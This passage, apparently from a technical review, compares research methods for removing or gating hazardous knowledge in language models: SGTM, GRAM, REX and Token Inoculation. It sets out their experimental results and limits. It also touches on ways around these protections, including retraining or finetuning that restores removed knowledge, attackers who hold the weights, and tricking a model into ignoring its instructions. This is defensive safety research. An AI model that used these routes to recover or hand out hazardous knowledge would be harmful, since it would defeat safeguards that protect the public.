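Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, reserves some parameters for the hazardous subject before pretraining begins. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 parallel heads in each attention layer and 64 of the 4,096 entries in each feedforward layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

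| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model has already learned to work without them while training on harmless text, so deleting them should do little damage.

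For labelled hazardous text, SGTM computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the ordinary parameters to zero. Goyal and colleagues do the same with unselected memory slots. SGTM is a variant of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their version blocked part of the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of the parameters that were supposed to learn. It left some layers free to learn from hazardous text as well. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with the 2024 version finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after a fifth of its training.

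Hazardous passages that a classifier misses are left unlabelled, so they can change any parameter, but much of their content still collects in the reserved part of the network. This effect is known as absorption. It occurs because labelled text has already trained the reserved entries to respond to the hazardous subject. As with memory slots, the more strongly an entry responds to a text, the more that text changes the entry's value. An unlabelled passage on the same subject therefore changes the reserved entries strongly, which tends to make them respond more to the next such passage.

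Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for this in a trained model. With all masks off, text on the removed subject produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than other text did. However, the ordinary parameters received updates of similar size from both kinds of text. This is hard to reconcile with how little those parameters seem to learn about the removed subject. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

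To measure leakage into the ordinary parameters, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

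$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With SGTM, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even when 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is an easy case because it has many words of its own, while hazardous biology shares most of its words with medicine.

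The more realistic test trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and aimed to remove biology. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so many articles on other topics still contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high percentage is good in the biology column and bad in the other two.

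| Method | Biology (%) | Neighbouring sciences (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM removed the most biology. An unfiltered model would need only 1 per cent of its training compute to match SGTM's knowledge of biology, compared with 5 per cent to match the weak filter's, so SGTM's lead is larger than it looks. SGTM also caused a moderate loss in the neighbouring sciences, much larger than the weak filter's, and a small loss in general knowledge. The filters improved general knowledge because more text about other subjects replaced the text they removed.

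The removal was also hard to undo. When the researchers deliberately retrained the models on biology, SGTM's model needed about seven times as much text as an RMU model to match an unfiltered one. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered model slightly less.

These models were too small to give meaningful WMDP scores, and Wikipedia's biology is mostly harmless. The experiments therefore show that knowledge of a broad subject can be confined, but they don't show that only the hazardous part of a subject can be.

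In principle, SGTM also gives the developer two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without. In the main experiment, however, the model had learned biology poorly even before the deletion, and an unfiltered model could reach the same level with 85 per cent less compute. With looser masking, this figure fell to 30 per cent, but the removal was somewhat less complete, at 88 per cent.

### Modules for approved users: GRAM

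Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for developers who want to keep both versions. Their gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are small feedforward networks that sit beside the ordinary feedforward layer, one for each restricted subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

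$E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary layer, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is a switch that the developer sets to 1 or 0. An approved laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else uses it with all the modules off. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. The design separates a few broad subjects, while the source-assigned neurons described earlier separate millions of articles.

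During training, a batch of virology text always updates the virology module. It also updates the rest of the network with a set probability, 50 per cent in the main experiment. A higher probability helps the model learn virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove. A fifth of the ordinary batches are run with a random module switched on, so that the rest of the network learns to work both with and without an active module.

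The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The ordinary data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted data was 1 per cent of that amount, split among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues measured performance by a compute ratio, where 0.6 means that an ordinary model reached the same loss after 60 per cent of its training.

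With complete labels, GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on ordinary text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five. A simpler method, pretraining a model on the ordinary data alone, freezing it and training a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject, did about as well. GRAM was better at combining subjects, though. Its virology score held steady with all four modules on, while the LoRA version got worse with several adapters on at once.

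GRAM's advantage was clearer when only half of the data had labels. Unlabelled batches could change its core and every module. The average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested this explanation directly. A ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the virology remains, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from ordinary English and general science.

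This may also explain a trend that Roland and colleagues found in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on the rest, and GRAM followed the same pattern. A larger model probably learns more that is specific to virology, so it loses more when virology is missing. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's result for the virology it was meant to keep also departed from the trend at 5 billion, which the researchers attribute to their settings.

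When Roland and colleagues retrained the models on a small sample of each removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a standard unlearning method lost most of its effect. They expect that a more determined effort would partly restore knowledge of the subject even in a filtered model. They don't know whether the separation survives the instruction training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they measured only loss, not what the model could do for a user.

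### Moving knowledge out of a finished model: REX

SGTM and GRAM both require a new pretraining run, so neither works on an existing model. Jin and colleagues published REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) in October 2026, a method designed for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2, in separate runs for biology and cybersecurity. They used WMDP's training corpus as the hazardous text and educational web pages as the general text.

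REX begins by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

where $f_i$ is how often the router chooses expert $i$. An expert chosen for 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 10 per cent of general ones scores 0.02, while one chosen for 9 and 1 per cent scores 0.08. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the background corpus in sparse memory finetuning, because it passes over experts that are busy with everything. The method then works as follows:

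1. Copy the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer, and shrink the outputs of the originals to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their size.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies and the router, and general text can use and change only the original experts and the router. Extra penalties steer hazardous tokens towards the copies and general tokens away from them.
3. Delete the copies.
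4. Apply RMU to the experts that remain.

The fourth step matters a lot. The table gives WMDP biology scores after each part of the process, and MMLU scores for the original and final models.

| Model | Original | Copies deleted | RMU without REX | Deletion, then RMU | MMLU, original to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 | 82.4 to 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 85.0 to 81.0 |
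| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 74.3 to 68.7 |

Deleting the copies accounts for only a fifth to two fifths of the total drop. Deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score, so the drop from deleting the copies isn't just an effect of losing experts. But most of the hazardous knowledge was still in the rest of the network until RMU suppressed it.

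Jin and colleagues instead emphasize that putting the copies back into the final Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8, and they conclude that the copies store the knowledge. The copies are enough to restore it, but the score of 62.9 without them shows that the original parameters still held much of it too. REX seems to duplicate the knowledge at least as much as it moves it. In four of the six runs, the copies didn't change during training, so any knowledge in them came from the original experts.

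The same comparison makes the damage look smaller than it is. Putting the copies back changed Qwen's MMLU score by less than three points, but the final model was more than five points below the original. Ten biology and health subjects account for 57 to 75 per cent of the MMLU loss in the biology runs, although they make up only 15 per cent of the questions. The final Intern-S2 model scored 68.2 per cent on these subjects, compared with 85.8 per cent after the same RMU step without REX. The procedure therefore removed much of the ordinary biology along with the hazardous knowledge. Removal can also damage unrelated abilities. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma reduced its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 71.4 to 53.6, though later finetuning restored most of the loss.

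REX does much better than RMU after further training. After the ordinary finetuning that raised RMU's biology score on Qwen from 44.1 to 78.3, REX's score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8. Among the methods that hadn't ruined the model, REX also scored lowest for both subjects on all three models. To get this result, the developer reattaches the copies, finetunes the whole model and deletes the copies again just before release. Deleting them removes much of the hazardous knowledge that finetuning would otherwise revive.

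Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies to reattach. Jin and colleagues came closer to that situation when they finetuned the model without the copies, and its biology scores rose to between 55.7 and 64.6 per cent. These scores are still lower than with RMU alone, but the protection is much weaker than the main result suggests. This test also used ordinary finetuning, whereas SGTM and GRAM were tested against deliberate retraining on the removed subject.

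The experiments don't vary the labels either. REX needs much less labelled text than a pretraining filter, and WMDP provides a ready-made corpus. But the rules for general text depend on that text being harmless, so any hazardous passages in the educational web pages would train the original experts to keep the knowledge REX is meant to remove.

### Keeping the knowledge and controlling access

Lee and colleagues think hazardous knowledge should not be removed, because a model that understands a hazardous question can refuse it more precisely. They expect a model trained only to refuse to also reject harmless questions that look similar. Their method, Token Inoculation (July 2026), inserts a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining. In finetuning, the model learns to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse the same question without it. The company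 running the model never supplies the marker to ordinary users.

They compared the method with others on Qwen2.5-14B. The MMLU column is an average over biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |

A score below 25 per cent is possible because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone blocked nearly every WMDP question, but it also made the model much less useful. Token Inoculation did slightly better than RMU on both measures.

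The difference was larger when the model had to write its own answers. With RMU, the model answered 91 per cent of the hazardous questions wrongly instead of refusing them. Other language models, acting as judges, found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 6.9 per cent for Token Inoculation and 45.0 per cent for the original model. This is a reason to be cautious about WMDP scores in general, since a model can get a multiple-choice question wrong and still reveal the knowledge in a written answer.

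To test whether knowledge makes refusals more precise, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the finetuning data from 30 to 100 per cent. They measured precision by

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective (correlation 0.54), which only moderately supports their view. Selectivity was also far from perfect. When asked for written answers, the model refused 30 per cent of the questions in a standard virology test, compared with 48 per cent after refusal training alone.

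Token Inoculation depends on the company keeping control of the model. The knowledge is still in the weights, so Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who hold them from their threat model. Only removal offers any protection for a model that anyone can download. The choice is less clear when users can reach the model only through a company's website. GRAM also keeps the knowledge, but in modules that users can't switch on by tricking the model into ignoring its instructions. Token Inoculation has to rely on the model's behaviour, but it does less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring science than the removal methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison, and it can be applied to a model that is already trained.

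After hazardous knowledge is removed, a model that can search the web or read a user's documents may still find it there, and can use it if the model still knows enough general science to understand it. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models have this weakness and expect models trained with SGTM to share it. They therefore see removal as one layer of protection among several.

### What carries over to memory slots

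As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of removing hazardous knowledge from a memory layer. The designs above use reserved neurons, modules and experts, and only some of their results apply to memory slots.

Separate storage does carry over to memory slots, because each slot has a fixed place in a table and clearing a known set of them is as easy as deleting a module. A developer who pretrains a model with a memory layer could reserve some slots and apply SGTM's rules to them, so that labelled hazardous text changes only those slots and the model never reads them when processing harmless text. Absorption might happen there too, because the model would read and change the reserved slots when unlabelled text matched their keys. AdamW can move parameters whose gradients are zero, as the section on choosing slots explained, so giving the reserved slots their own optimizer would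 be a sensible precaution. GRAM follows SGTM in using a separate optimizer for each group of parameters.

Sparse memory finetuning most resembles the LoRA method that nearly matched GRAM. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data, freeze everything except the memory values, and teach the restricted subject by updating selected slots. Approved users would get the updated table and everyone else would get the old one. This should work only as well as the filter, because the frozen network would already have learned from any hazardous text that the filter missed. The LoRA method did badly for this reason when half of the data had no labels.

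It would be much harder to remove hazardous knowledge from slots that a model filled during ordinary pretraining, because slots chosen by usage carry no hazard label. A developer could rank them much as REX ranks experts, with hazardous text as the new batch and ordinary science as the background corpus. The ranking would find slots that hazardous text uses unusually often, but some of them would probably serve harmless virology too, and it would miss hazardous knowledge in slots that both kinds of text use. REX also trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies, and deleting them still left biology scores of 63 to 70 per cent. Clearing slots without that training could easily remove less. The experiment with Monet's subject-related experts is encouraging, but those experts make up most of that model's feedforward capacity, whereas Lin and colleagues' model has one memory layer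 among 22 blocks.

The larger problem is that the rest of the network can also learn hazardous knowledge. SGTM reserves parameters in the attention and feedforward layers of every block. When Shilov and colleagues let hazardous text update the attention layers and part of each feedforward layer, the trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge became worse than with either filter. A memory layer in one block would leave far more of the network open to such updates.

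Skills are especially likely to be stored outside the memory table. When Han, Jung and colleagues made every n-gram lookup in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash return zero, the model's score on PopQA's factual questions fell by about half, but its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems hardly changed. If models with memory layers separate facts from skills in a similar way, clearing slots might remove names and quantities but leave most of the ability to reason about them. Sparse memory finetuning couldn't change that ability either, since it updates only memory slots.
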